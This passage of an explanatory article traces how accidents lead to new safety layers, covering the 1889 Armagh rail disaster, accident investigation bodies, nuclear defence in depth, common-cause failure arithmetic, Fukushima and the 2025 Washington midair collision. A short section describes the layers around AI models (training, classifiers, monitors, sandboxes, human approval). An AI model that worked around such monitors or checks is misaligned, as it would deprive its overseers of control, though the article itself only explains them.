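# Safety layers added after accidents, in transport, industry and AI

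## How does an accident lead to a new safety layer?

A safety layer is a device, rule, person or procedure that can prevent an accident or make it less severe when something else has failed. Seat belts, railway signals, relief valves on boilers and the second pilot in a cockpit are all examples. Most industries added many of their layers over decades, often after a crash or an explosion exposed a gap, and usually kept the older ones in place. Makers of automated cars and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do the same.

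A railway collision in Ireland in 1889 is a useful example of the process because the accident, the inquiry and the resulting law all happened within twelve weeks.

### The Armagh collision

On the morning of 12 June 1889, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland ran an excursion train from Armagh to Warrenpoint, mostly for Sunday school children. Major-General C. S. Hutchinson investigated the disaster that followed for the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways. His report, transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), describes the train's journey almost minute by minute.

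The train had fifteen vehicles and an engine with little power to spare. A continuous vacuum brake let the driver brake the whole train from the engine. But the brake was not automatic, so its blocks gripped only while there was a vacuum in the pipe and released if the pipe came apart.

At 10.33 the engine stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long climb. The railway's chief clerk, a Mr Elliott, was in charge and decided to split the train, take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. He told the rear guard to tighten the hand brake and put stones behind the wheels. A second guard then uncoupled the brake pipe behind the fifth vehicle. This released the vacuum brake on the rear ten vehicles, which were full of passengers, and left only one hand brake and about ten stones to hold them on the slope.

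The driver let the engine drop back slightly to get started, and the front portion bumped the rear. The ten rear vehicles crushed the stones, their hand brake did not hold, and they ran a mile and a half downhill into the next passenger train, which had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the excursion. Hutchinson estimated the runaway's speed at about 40 miles an hour. By the time he reported, on 8 July, 78 people had died, and the railway counted 260 injured.

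Hutchinson also repeated the climb with the same engine and a matching train. The hand brake alone held all ten vehicles when the front portion bumped them, with no stones behind the rear wheels. He concluded that either the guard had not applied the brake properly on the day, or a passenger had meddled with the handle after the guard climbed down to place stones. The company's rules also covered the situation. One forbade the guard of a heavy train to leave his van until he was sure of his brake, and another required a guard to go back 1,200 yards to stop any following train. All of these safety layers failed within about a quarter of an hour.

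Hutchinson then asked what would have changed the outcome. An automatic brake comes on when its pipe is broken, instead of releasing as the excursion train's brake did. With one fitted, the rear vehicles would have stayed where they were when the guard uncoupled the pipe, despite the bump, and the collision "would in all human probability have been prevented".

Hutchinson's other main point was block working, a system in which signalmen use the telegraph to confirm that a stretch of track is clear and allow only one train onto it at a time. Block working would have kept the second train at the Armagh platform. The runaway would have lost speed on the gentler slope and the level track near the station, then hit a standing engine. If the signalman had left the points (the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another) in their normal position, it would have run into the goods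 yard instead. Hutchinson expected a less deadly crash in either case. New lines already had to use block working, but the Armagh branch had opened in 1864, before that requirement, and nobody had updated it.

The law that followed also dealt with a third device, interlocking, which connects the levers for points and signals so that a signalman cannot clear a signal for a route on which the points lie the wrong way. Hutchinson's conclusions contain no finding about interlocking. He did not attribute the accident to a wrong signal or wrongly set points, so interlocking would probably have made no difference that morning.

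### The Act of 1889

All three devices were familiar by then. Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, records an MP pointing out six days after the crash that in 1877 the Board of Trade had urged the companies to fit better brakes. Its inspectors had repeated the advice in reports on many hundreds of accidents since. Yet 18 per cent of English rolling stock still had no continuous brake, and another 22 per cent had brakes that fell short of the Board's conditions. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister responsible, accepted the figures as practically correct. Until then, the state had relied on publicity. A speaker in another debate listed the laws of 1871, 1873 and 1878, which required companies to file returns on their accidents and on their progress with block working, interlocking and brakes.

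Hicks Beach promised to consider a bill that session if Hutchinson found that an automatic brake would have made a difference at Armagh. When the bill came up on 2 August, according to Hansard, Hicks Beach read out Hutchinson's passages on brakes and block working. He added cases from the accident returns for 1888, including a collision that the inspectors blamed on poor interlocking. That is how interlocking came to share a clause with brakes and block working, although it had no bearing on Armagh. He had already withdrawn a broader bill in the face of opposition. Several MPs regretted the loss of its clause on couplings, because wagon buffers crushed a number of railwaymen to death every year.

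The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which became law on 30 August, gave the Board of Trade power to order a company to adopt block working, interlocking and continuous brakes by a set date. People often say the Act made all three compulsory, which is true in effect, though the requirement came through the Board's orders. The brake had to apply itself if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be usable by both driver and guards, and be in regular daily use. Lord Balfour told the House of Lords that the Board did not intend to name a particular make, and that any brake that met the conditions would do (Hansard, 22 August). If a company defaulted, the Board could go to the Railway and Canal Commission to enforce the order. The Act also let companies borrow at up to 5 per cent interest to pay for the work.

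Installing the safety measures took longer than passing the law. At the end of 1890 the Great Northern used absolute block working on 14 per cent of its double line and under 9 per cent of its single line, and it had interlocked the levers at 125 of 473 places. By then the Board had given it eighteen months from 20 November 1890 to complete all three measures, which set the deadline almost three years after the collision. The Board had also authorised £60,220 of new capital for the work, as Hicks Beach confirmed in Hansard in June 1891.

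### From accident to retrofit

Armagh followed the usual sequence: an accident, an investigation, a recommendation, a rule, and a retrofit, which means fitting a new layer to equipment already in service. In 1889 the Board of Trade investigated the accident, made the recommendations and, once Parliament had given it the power, issued the rules. Governments today tend to divide these tasks among separate bodies.

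In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident and significant accidents on railways and other transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it issued 131 recommendations that year, 14 of them urgent. The NTSB cannot order anyone to carry them out. Congress and the regulators, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and the Federal Railroad Administration for trains, make the rules. Airlines, railways and manufacturers then install the equipment.

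The recipient of an NTSB recommendation need not adopt it, as the FAA explains on its page about this correspondence, but must state what it will or will not do and why. Under the federal code published by govinfo, the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days.

In Britain, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigates rail accidents and addresses its recommendations to the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), and to other public bodies where appropriate. The regulation *Recommendations of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch* requires those bodies to consider each recommendation, act on it "where appropriate", and report back within an agreed period of no more than twelve months. According to ORR's *Handling RAIB recommendations*, the regulator also assesses what the companies have done and, if no action will be taken, tells RAIB why.

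One argument for keeping investigation and regulation separate is that an investigator who does not have to pay for a measure, or defend its cost, can say plainly what would have prevented the accident. The regulator has to ask whether the measure is worth having everywhere. An older study from the National Academies found that the FAA rarely adopted a recommendation unless it could show that the benefits exceeded the costs, while the NTSB worked under no such constraint. In testimony published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA said that it takes action on the vast majority of the NTSB's recommendations, though "takes action" could include doing something other than what the NTSB asked.

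In one recent case, the push for a new safety layer has moved from the regulator to the legislature. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Aircraft in crowded airspace already had to broadcast their position, but they did not have to carry ADS-B In, the receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB had recommended making the receiver mandatory since 2008 but had not persuaded the FAA, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The FAA changed some procedures after the collision, and KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that controllers may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

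Supporters of requiring the ADS-B In receiver turned to Congress. The pilots' union renewed its call for a mandate in September, according to *ALPA Renews Push for ADS-B In Mandate at Annual Safety Forum* (Walsh, 2026). The NTSB thought a House bill was too weak, and in its comments urged the House simply to direct the FAA to do what the NTSB had recommended. House and Senate leaders reached an agreement in principle in November 2026. In early December they still had not settled the provisions for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

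The sequence can also end in a change much less visible than a cockpit display. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* describes new maintenance guidance for the DHC-3, a small propeller aircraft. It gives mechanics better inspection criteria and clearer assembly steps for a part that helps the pilot raise and lower the nose. The archive also records that the FAA accepted a recommendation for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. These give future investigators better evidence, but they are not a safety layer in the sense used here, because a recorder cannot prevent or soften the accident it records.

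### What a layer does

Layers act at different points in an accident, and Armagh has examples of each. Some layers prevent the dangerous event from starting, as an automatic brake would have done on the hill. Others detect the danger while someone can still act, as the second train's fireman did when he spotted the runaway some 500 yards off. Others contain the event so that it doesn't spread. Points set for the goods yard would have taken the runaway off the passenger line, and after the impact the second train's driver and guard used their hand brakes to stop its broken portions from rolling on towards Armagh.

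A mitigating layer reduces the harm from an event once nobody can prevent it. The driver of the second train did this by slowing from about 25 miles an hour to about 5. The locked doors on the excursion train had the opposite effect. Staff had locked them to keep children from opening them while the train was moving, and Hutchinson thought this had very probably kept some passengers from getting out while the runaway was still slow.

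The same device can prevent some accidents and only mitigate others. Block working normally prevents collisions between trains, but at Armagh it would only have mitigated one. Nuclear engineers use a finer scheme, with five levels, for defence in depth, which means designing a system so that several successive layers must fail before serious harm occurs.

Three further terms describe how layers relate to one another.

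- **Redundancy** means having more than one means of performing the same safety function. A bicycle with two brakes has it.
- **Diversity** means making the redundant means different in kind, so that one flaw does not disable them all. Someone who backs up a mains-powered alarm clock with a wind-up one will still wake on time after a power cut.
- **Independence** is the condition that the failure of one layer makes the failure of another no more likely. A spare house key left with a neighbour meets it. A spare on the same ring as the first key does not, because whoever loses one loses both.

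The hand brake and the stones at Armagh were redundant and different in kind, but they were not independent, because the guard had to leave the brake handle to place the stones. Hutchinson blamed Elliott for this, since it gave passengers the chance to meddle with the brake. Placing the stones may therefore have disabled the brake, which Hutchinson's experiment showed was strong enough to hold the train by itself.

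### Layers around an AI model

The same terms apply to AI models that answer questions or operate a computer for a user. Developers rely on five main kinds of layer. Training makes the model refuse harmful requests and follow its instructions more reliably. A classifier is a model that labels text, actions or internal activity as safe or unsafe, often to block what is unsafe. A monitor watches the model's actions or reasoning while it works, and raises an alert or stops the run. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. Human approval means the model must wait for a person's consent before certain steps, such as deleting files or making a payment. Training and human approval mainly prevent harm, monitors detect it, sandboxes contain it, and classifiers can prevent or detect it depending on where they are placed. These layers do little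 to mitigate harm after it occurs. Once a model has damaged an outside system, it is largely up to the people who run that system to limit the harm.

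## Why should several layers be safer than one?

Every safety layer fails sometimes, however well designed it is. A second layer can keep one failure from causing an accident. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) give the example of a ship in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, no matter how much effort goes into perfecting the single engine. Using four different types of engine makes losing all power even less likely.

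The example works only if the engines stop for different reasons. Four engines that burn dirty fuel from the same tank may all stop within minutes. The benefit of a second layer therefore depends on how often one cause disables both, which is usually much harder to estimate than the failure rate of either layer alone. Nuclear engineers, who built their whole approach to safety on layers, ran into this difficulty early.

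### From trenches to reactors

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the First World War, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, by its historian Thomas Wellock. The French and German armies dug several connected lines of trenches, so that an enemy who broke through the front still had others to cross. Engineers on the Manhattan Project, the Second World War programme to build an atomic bomb, borrowed the language for the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup for the backup shutdown system. That last device, which they called the "last ditch", would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

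After the war, safety committees at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, sorted these defences into features that made a reactor inherently safe, physical barriers, and active systems that shut the reactor down and cooled it. The experts disagreed about which mattered most. They also had no good way to calculate how likely an accident was, so adding another barrier allowed for what the engineers did not know. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this early approach to reactor safety as a cautious, qualitative philosophy, with defence in depth as one of its three principles.

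In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, which estimated the damage from the worst accident its analysts could imagine at a typical power reactor. They judged such an accident extremely unlikely. In the passages that Drouin and colleagues reproduce, the AEC explained that it licensed plants on the principle that they must have "multiple lines of defense". Even if an accident destroyed the core, the public would be safe unless the accident also breached both the reactor vessel and the container around it. The AEC accepted that a single accident could breach both if it was violent enough, but expected such accidents to be rarer.

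The AEC had written of a "second line of defense" in a letter to Congress a year earlier. The term "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in 1958, in a description of Hanford's plutonium extraction processes. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. According to Wellock, he meant a strategy for both preventing accidents and containing what they released, with "multiple safeguards against the occurrence of a serious accident".

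Over the next few years the AEC's staff settled on three lines of defense. Clifford Beck, its deputy director of regulation, listed them for Congress in 1967: high quality in design, construction and operation; safety systems that stop a mishap from growing; and systems that limit the consequences if it grows anyway. An internal study group endorsed the approach in 1969 but wanted most of the effort to go into building plants that ran predictably. At public hearings in 1971, AEC staff added that quality assurance should keep the lines "as nearly independent as practicable".

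In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost control of a reactor, and much of its core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's task force on the accident concluded that any level of prevention has a limit, because systems and operators can interact in unforeseen ways and several components can share an undiscovered flaw.

### The five levels

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set out the five levels of defence in depth in its 1996 report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10).

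| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Wide design margins, proven materials, preventive maintenance |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Automatic controls that limit reactor power or pressure |
| 3 | Control the accidents the designers planned for | Emergency cooling after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Filtered vents that relieve pressure in the containment building |
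| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Sheltering, evacuation and controls on food |

Suppose a coolant pipe in a nuclear plant begins to corrode. The right choice of metal should have prevented this, and regular inspection should find the thin spot before the pipe breaks. If it does break, emergency cooling keeps the fuel from melting. If that fails too, the operators try to protect the containment building with whatever they have, including any source of fresh water. If radioactive material still escapes, the authorities shelter or evacuate people nearby.

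The advisory group put prevention first because a plant becomes less predictable as it moves away from normal operation. It also anticipated that having several layers could tempt people to let one lapse. Operators may not keep a reactor running without one element of its defences just because the others work, and designers may not use Level 4 to excuse weaknesses in Levels 1 to 3.

The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" and named hazards that could destroy that independence. A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. The group recommended keeping redundant equipment physically apart to protect against these hazards. It recommended diversity to protect against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance, because distance does not help when two pumps have the same faulty part. In *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth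 Approach Today to Protect the Public*, Drouin gives pumps in separate compartments with separate pipes as an example of independence, and a motor-driven pump backed up by a steam-powered one as an example of diversity.

For a few failures, the group saw no feasible way to provide independent levels of protection. If the steel vessel that holds the reactor core suddenly burst, little could prevent a severe accident. Designers therefore rely, in effect, on making one layer very good, by choosing materials carefully, adding extra margins and inspecting the vessel repeatedly.

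### Reason's slices of cheese

By the 1980s many industries had elaborate defences but were still having disasters. The psychologist James Reason studied several of these disasters, including the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge. Reason (1990) argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that each accident needed several causes together, many of which had been present long before the accident.

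Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors with an immediate effect, made by people such as pilots and control room staff, from latent failures. In the narrow sense, a latent failure is a fault in a layer that goes unnoticed until the layer is needed. The brake on the excursion train at Armagh had such a fault, which did no harm until somebody uncoupled the pipe. Reason used the term more broadly, to include poor decisions by designers, managers and regulators that weaken the defences later.

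The Herald's overworked and undermanned crew left harbour with the bow doors open, under pressure from management to keep a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship low at the front. At Chernobyl, the test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling, and they later disabled the reactor's remaining defences as they struggled to complete the test.

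Reason also cited a US nuclear industry body's review of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984, which counted 387 root causes. At least 92 per cent were man-made, but he estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by management. He concluded that safety specialists would do more good by looking for latent failures in advance than by trying to stop operators from making errors.

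The well-known picture of this theory took years to develop. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to a pub in 1987, where John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes came from the nuclear idea of defence in depth. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested comparing them to Swiss cheese. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, used the image to explain the theory to doctors. Each slice is a layer of defence with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

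The image is appealing because it explains why a weak layer can go unnoticed for years, since the other layers stop what it misses, and why investigators so often find several failures behind one disaster. Cook (1998) likewise observed in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short list of observations, that catastrophe in heavily defended systems requires multiple failures.

But the image leaves a good deal out. Safeguard's *Pure Reason* describes it as a picture of the final arrangement of holes that cannot show how defences wear away over months or years. Reason once tried to fix this by adding a mouse that nibbled at one of the slices. Other researchers object that the arrow through the holes implies a simple chain of causes, or that the picture doesn't help investigators decide what counts as a slice or a hole in a real organisation. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model,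 though he had never intended it as a testable theory.

Even people who use the Swiss cheese diagram read it differently. Thomas Perneger showed it without its labels to health professionals in a survey published as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005). Larouzee and Le Coze report that most respondents thought fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose the option of adding a barrier. Only about half read the arrow as the path to an accident.

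Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, raised the most important objection for anyone deciding whether to add a layer. She wrote in 2011 that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent. Holes that open and close at random in each slice will rarely line up, but they will line up far more often if something opens holes in several slices at once.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Swiss Cheese Model* lists three possible layers of defence against operating on the wrong side of the body: a convention for marking left and right on scans, a mark that the surgeon signs on the patient, and a check of the record and the mark in the operating room. A single error can get past all three. If somebody labels the scan wrongly and the surgeon relies on it, the mark will be wrong too, and the final check may miss the error because the record and the mark agree.

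Larouzee and Le Coze reply that critics of the model mostly look at the simplified picture from 2000. A version from 1993 had a separate arrow for management decisions that weaken the barriers directly, so Reason did recognise that one cause can weaken several layers. This is a fair defence of his theory, but it does not help much with the simplified picture, which is what most people have seen. Engineers also cannot use either version to estimate how often the holes will line up.

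### How much a shared cause takes away

If two layers each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000. A third independent layer of the same quality reduces this to once in a million.

Multiplying the layers' individual failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. In general, the probability that both layers fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If the second always fails when the first does, that conditional probability is 1 and the second layer adds no protection.

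Multiplying the layers' failure rates also seems to make a very low overall failure rate easier to demonstrate. Testers can establish that a layer fails about once in 100 demands with a manageable number of trials, but they would need tens of thousands to show that a single layer fails only once in 10,000 demands. The IAEA group noted that if a plant has several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can check the failure rates against experience. However, testing each layer on its own gives no evidence that the layers are independent, which engineers assume when they multiply the results.

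A common-cause failure is the failure of several layers from one shared cause, such as a flood, a design error or a wrong setting. In the 1970s Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer in the nuclear industry, proposed a simple way to include such failures in the calculation. His beta-factor model divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β of them comes from causes that disable every layer at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, affects only that layer. For two identical layers this gives:

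P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

Suppose each of two layers fails with probability *p* = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The chance that both layers fail separately by coincidence is ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.009² = 0.000081, and the chance that a shared cause disables them together is β*p* = 0.001. The total is about 0.00108, which is about eleven times the 0.0001 predicted if all failures were independent, even though nine in ten are.

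A third identical layer reduces the coincidence term from 0.000081 to less than 0.000001. The shared term stays at 0.001, so the total drops only from about 0.0011 to about 0.0010. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β, with each layer failing once in 100 demands.

| Share of failures common to all layers (β) | Two layers fail together once in | Three layers fail together once in |
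|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 demands | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.01 | about 5,050 | about 9,900 |
| 0.05 | about 1,690 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 | about 925 | about 1,000 |

With β at 0.1, adding a third copy gains about 8 per cent, while halving β with only two layers gains over 80 per cent. Using different kinds of layer can therefore matter more than adding layers. If the original layer fails once in 100 demands, pairing it with a completely independent backup that fails once in ten gives a joint failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Under these assumptions, that is slightly better than adding an identical backup, even though the identical backup would fail only once in 100 demands.

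This model is crude because it treats every shared cause as disabling every layer. A real one might disable two layers and leave the third working, and engineers have since developed versions that allow for this. A bigger problem is that β is hard to estimate, because common-cause failures are rare and there is little data on them. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, a large attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents, had an appendix on these failures. Twenty years later, the IAEA group still listed common causes among the things that were difficult to quantify, alongside software reliability and some types of human error. It advised designers to limit these effects through design instead of relying on a calculation.

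### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software is an extreme case. If two computers run the same program, a bug will make both give the same wrong answer, so β is 1 for programming errors. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The computers run all the versions and take a majority vote. If the teams make their mistakes independently, the vote should almost always be right.

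In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile defence system. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

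Six of the versions never failed, and the worst gave a wrong answer on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on a few of these as many as eight did. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with more than 99 per cent confidence.

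The students had not copied each other. When the researchers later examined the faults with a colleague, Susan Brilliant, they found that some students had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some inputs, such as awkward geometric arrangements of points, were harder to handle correctly.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently if some inputs are harder than others. In their model, the probability that two versions fail on the same random input equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails once in 100 inputs. Two versions written in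 isolation fail together once in 1,000 inputs, which is ten times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. Keeping the teams apart does not prevent this, because both face the same hard inputs.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected strongly. He and his colleagues argued that the experiment had not followed the strict development rules they recommended. They also thought more thorough acceptance testing would have caught many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, and had never claimed that several versions were no better than one.

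Both sides were partly right. Analyses of the same data found that three versions taking a vote failed less often than a single version by a factor in the tens. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been in the hundreds. An aircraft manufacturer cannot infer what factor to expect from student programs for one small problem. But the experiment did show that having different people write the versions does not by itself justify multiplying their failure rates. Anyone claiming the full benefit has to show that the versions fail on different inputs. The same applies to AI developers who use one model to check another, since both models may fail on the same unusual request.

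In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two versions can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. So it is better to choose methods with different weaknesses than to rely on separate teams to differ by chance.

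### One flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake off the coast of Japan disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling. These layers worked as intended for about fifty minutes.

Then a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was designed for came over its defences. The water wrecked the seawater pumps that carried away heat. It also flooded generators, switchgear and, at two of the operating reactors, the last-resort batteries. Only one of the site's 13 diesel generators could still supply electricity. If twelve generators were independent and each failed once in 100 demands, all twelve would fail together once in 10²⁴ demands. That number is meaningless here because most of the equipment was low down on the same stretch of coast.

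The plant did have some diversity, since most of its generators relied on seawater for cooling but a few used air. One of the air-cooled generators, at reactor 6, kept running, and workers used it to save reactors 5 and 6, which had been shut down before the earthquake. Two other air-cooled generators also survived the water, but they were useless because the switchgear that distributed their power was in the same flooded basements and failed.

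The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 all melted. Some of reactor 3's batteries had stayed dry, and the operators kept it cool for about a day and a half, but they could not restore lasting power in time. By then the flood had weakened defences well beyond the emergency cooling of Level 3. Operators tried to manage a severe accident with dead instruments and vents that were hard to open without power, and earthquake damage disrupted the emergency response outside the plant. In 1996 the IAEA group had warned of this kind of event, in which a flood causes an accident and disables the means of coping with it.

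The accident also involved a latent failure in Reason's broad sense. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company did not raise its defences before the wave came.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every US nuclear plant to prepare for an event that disabled its normal and backup power, whatever the cause. Adding more generators of the same type in the same building would have done little, for the same reason the third layer in the table does little. The industry instead developed a programme called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It relies mainly on portable equipment, such as pumps, generators, hoses and cables, that workers can bring to the reactor and connect after the event.

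FLEX works in three phases. At first the operators rely on equipment already installed in the plant, mainly pumps driven by the reactor's steam, and batteries. Before the batteries run out, workers connect the portable equipment from elsewhere on the site. Later, heavier equipment arrives from two national centres, near Memphis and Phoenix, which the industry set up to reach any US plant within about a day.

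The portable equipment differs from the installed systems in several ways that should lower β. It stays disconnected until workers need it, so an electrical fault in the plant cannot reach it. Plants store it in places protected against floods, earthquakes and storms, and they keep a spare set beyond what their reactors require. The pumps and generators can connect at more than one point, so if water or debris blocks one connection, the crew can try another. The equipment supplies water and power rather than protecting against one particular hazard, so planners do not have to predict which hazard will strike.

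Portable equipment adds diversity but relies more on people. An emergency generator in a nuclear plant normally starts by itself within seconds. A FLEX generator needs a crew to clear the route, tow it into position and run the cables while the batteries are draining, possibly at night after an earthquake. The crew may be dealing with damage elsewhere on the site, so the event that disables the installed equipment can also delay its portable replacement.

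## Do accidents bring the right layers, and soon enough?

The NRC ordered the changes that became FLEX a year after the Fukushima tsunami, although the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that such a wave was possible. An accident can lead to a new layer by showing engineers a danger they had missed, or by persuading a government or a company to pay for protection against a danger that specialists already knew about. In the second case, people died because the decision to add protection came too late.

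### What failure teaches

De Havilland's tests failed to reveal a weakness in its Comet, the first jet airliner. The company had put a section of the cabin through about 18,000 cycles of pressure before the metal failed, which seemed more than enough. After two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, government investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure to imitate flights. It split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had accidentally strengthened its test section by overloading it in an earlier test.

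In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) estimated how an organisation's chance of a failed orbital rocket launch changed as its successes and failures accumulated. Past failures improved later performance more than past successes did, and the benefit lasted longer. Launches suit this kind of study because rockets fail fairly often and failures are hard to hide. The result may not carry over to industries where accidents are rare. An organisation that has failed a lot may also have more easy faults left to fix, and that effect is hard to separate from better learning.

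The space shuttle shows why people can learn so little from a success. In October 2002, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. Atlantis landed safely, and NASA kept flying shuttles. Three months later, foam from the same part of Columbia's tank hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven crew members died. The board that investigated the accident then made 29 recommendations.

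Accidents also make politicians more willing to change policy, as Armagh did in 1889, but they don't determine which change a government will choose. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and colleagues, 2017) collects case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Government responses varied a great deal, even to the same event. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France and the United States kept theirs running and added equipment.

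### Fitting the last accident

A layer added after an accident may protect only against a repeat of that accident. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with a law that phased out single-hulled tankers in US waters by 2015. A second hull can keep the oil in when a ship hits a rock, but it doesn't protect against a blowout at a well. In 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a much larger spill.

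Attention also tends to go to accidents that kill many people at once. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads in a typical recent year, mostly one or two at a time, and hardly any of those crashes lead to a hearing in Congress. Even a well-known safety gap may stay open until a disaster, as happened with automatic train control, which the NTSB had wanted for decades before Congress required it in 2008.

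Hindsight makes this last complaint look somewhat stronger than it is. The NTSB has issued thousands of recommendations, and people remember the rejected ones that a later accident seemed to vindicate. A regulator that adopted every recommendation would have spent a lot of money on layers that never prevented an accident.

### The collision over Washington

The collision near Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 is a good test of these arguments because the investigators documented what people knew beforehand. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave the Senate the agency's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). She reported that the airliner was approaching from the south at night when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. The approach to that runway crossed a helicopter route along the Potomac, and an Army Black Hawk was flying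 down it. The published altitude limit for helicopters there was 200 feet, but even one that kept to it and followed the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach.

Several safety layers were in use that night. The table compares the warnings people received with the warnings the NTSB's simulations produced for equipment they lacked or were probably not using.

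| Seconds before the collision | Event | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | ADS-B In tells the airliner's crew where the helicopter is | Simulated |
| 48 | A tablet alerts the helicopter's crew to the airliner | Simulated |
| 35 | ADS-B In alerts the airliner's crew again | Simulated |
| About 26 | The tower's conflict alert goes off | Real |
| About 20 | The airliner's own system announces "Traffic, traffic", and the controller asks the helicopter's crew if they can see the airliner | Real |
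| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but its crew miss most of the message | Real |
| About 1 | The airliner's crew see the helicopter | Real |

The main layer was visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the airliner in sight. But the cockpit recording suggests the crew had no idea they were about to collide, and Homendy thought the instructor had probably got into the habit of replying before he had found the traffic. The tower also had a conflict alert, but it went off so often that it was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, and earlier research had estimated that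 over 80 per cent of such alerts were a nuisance.

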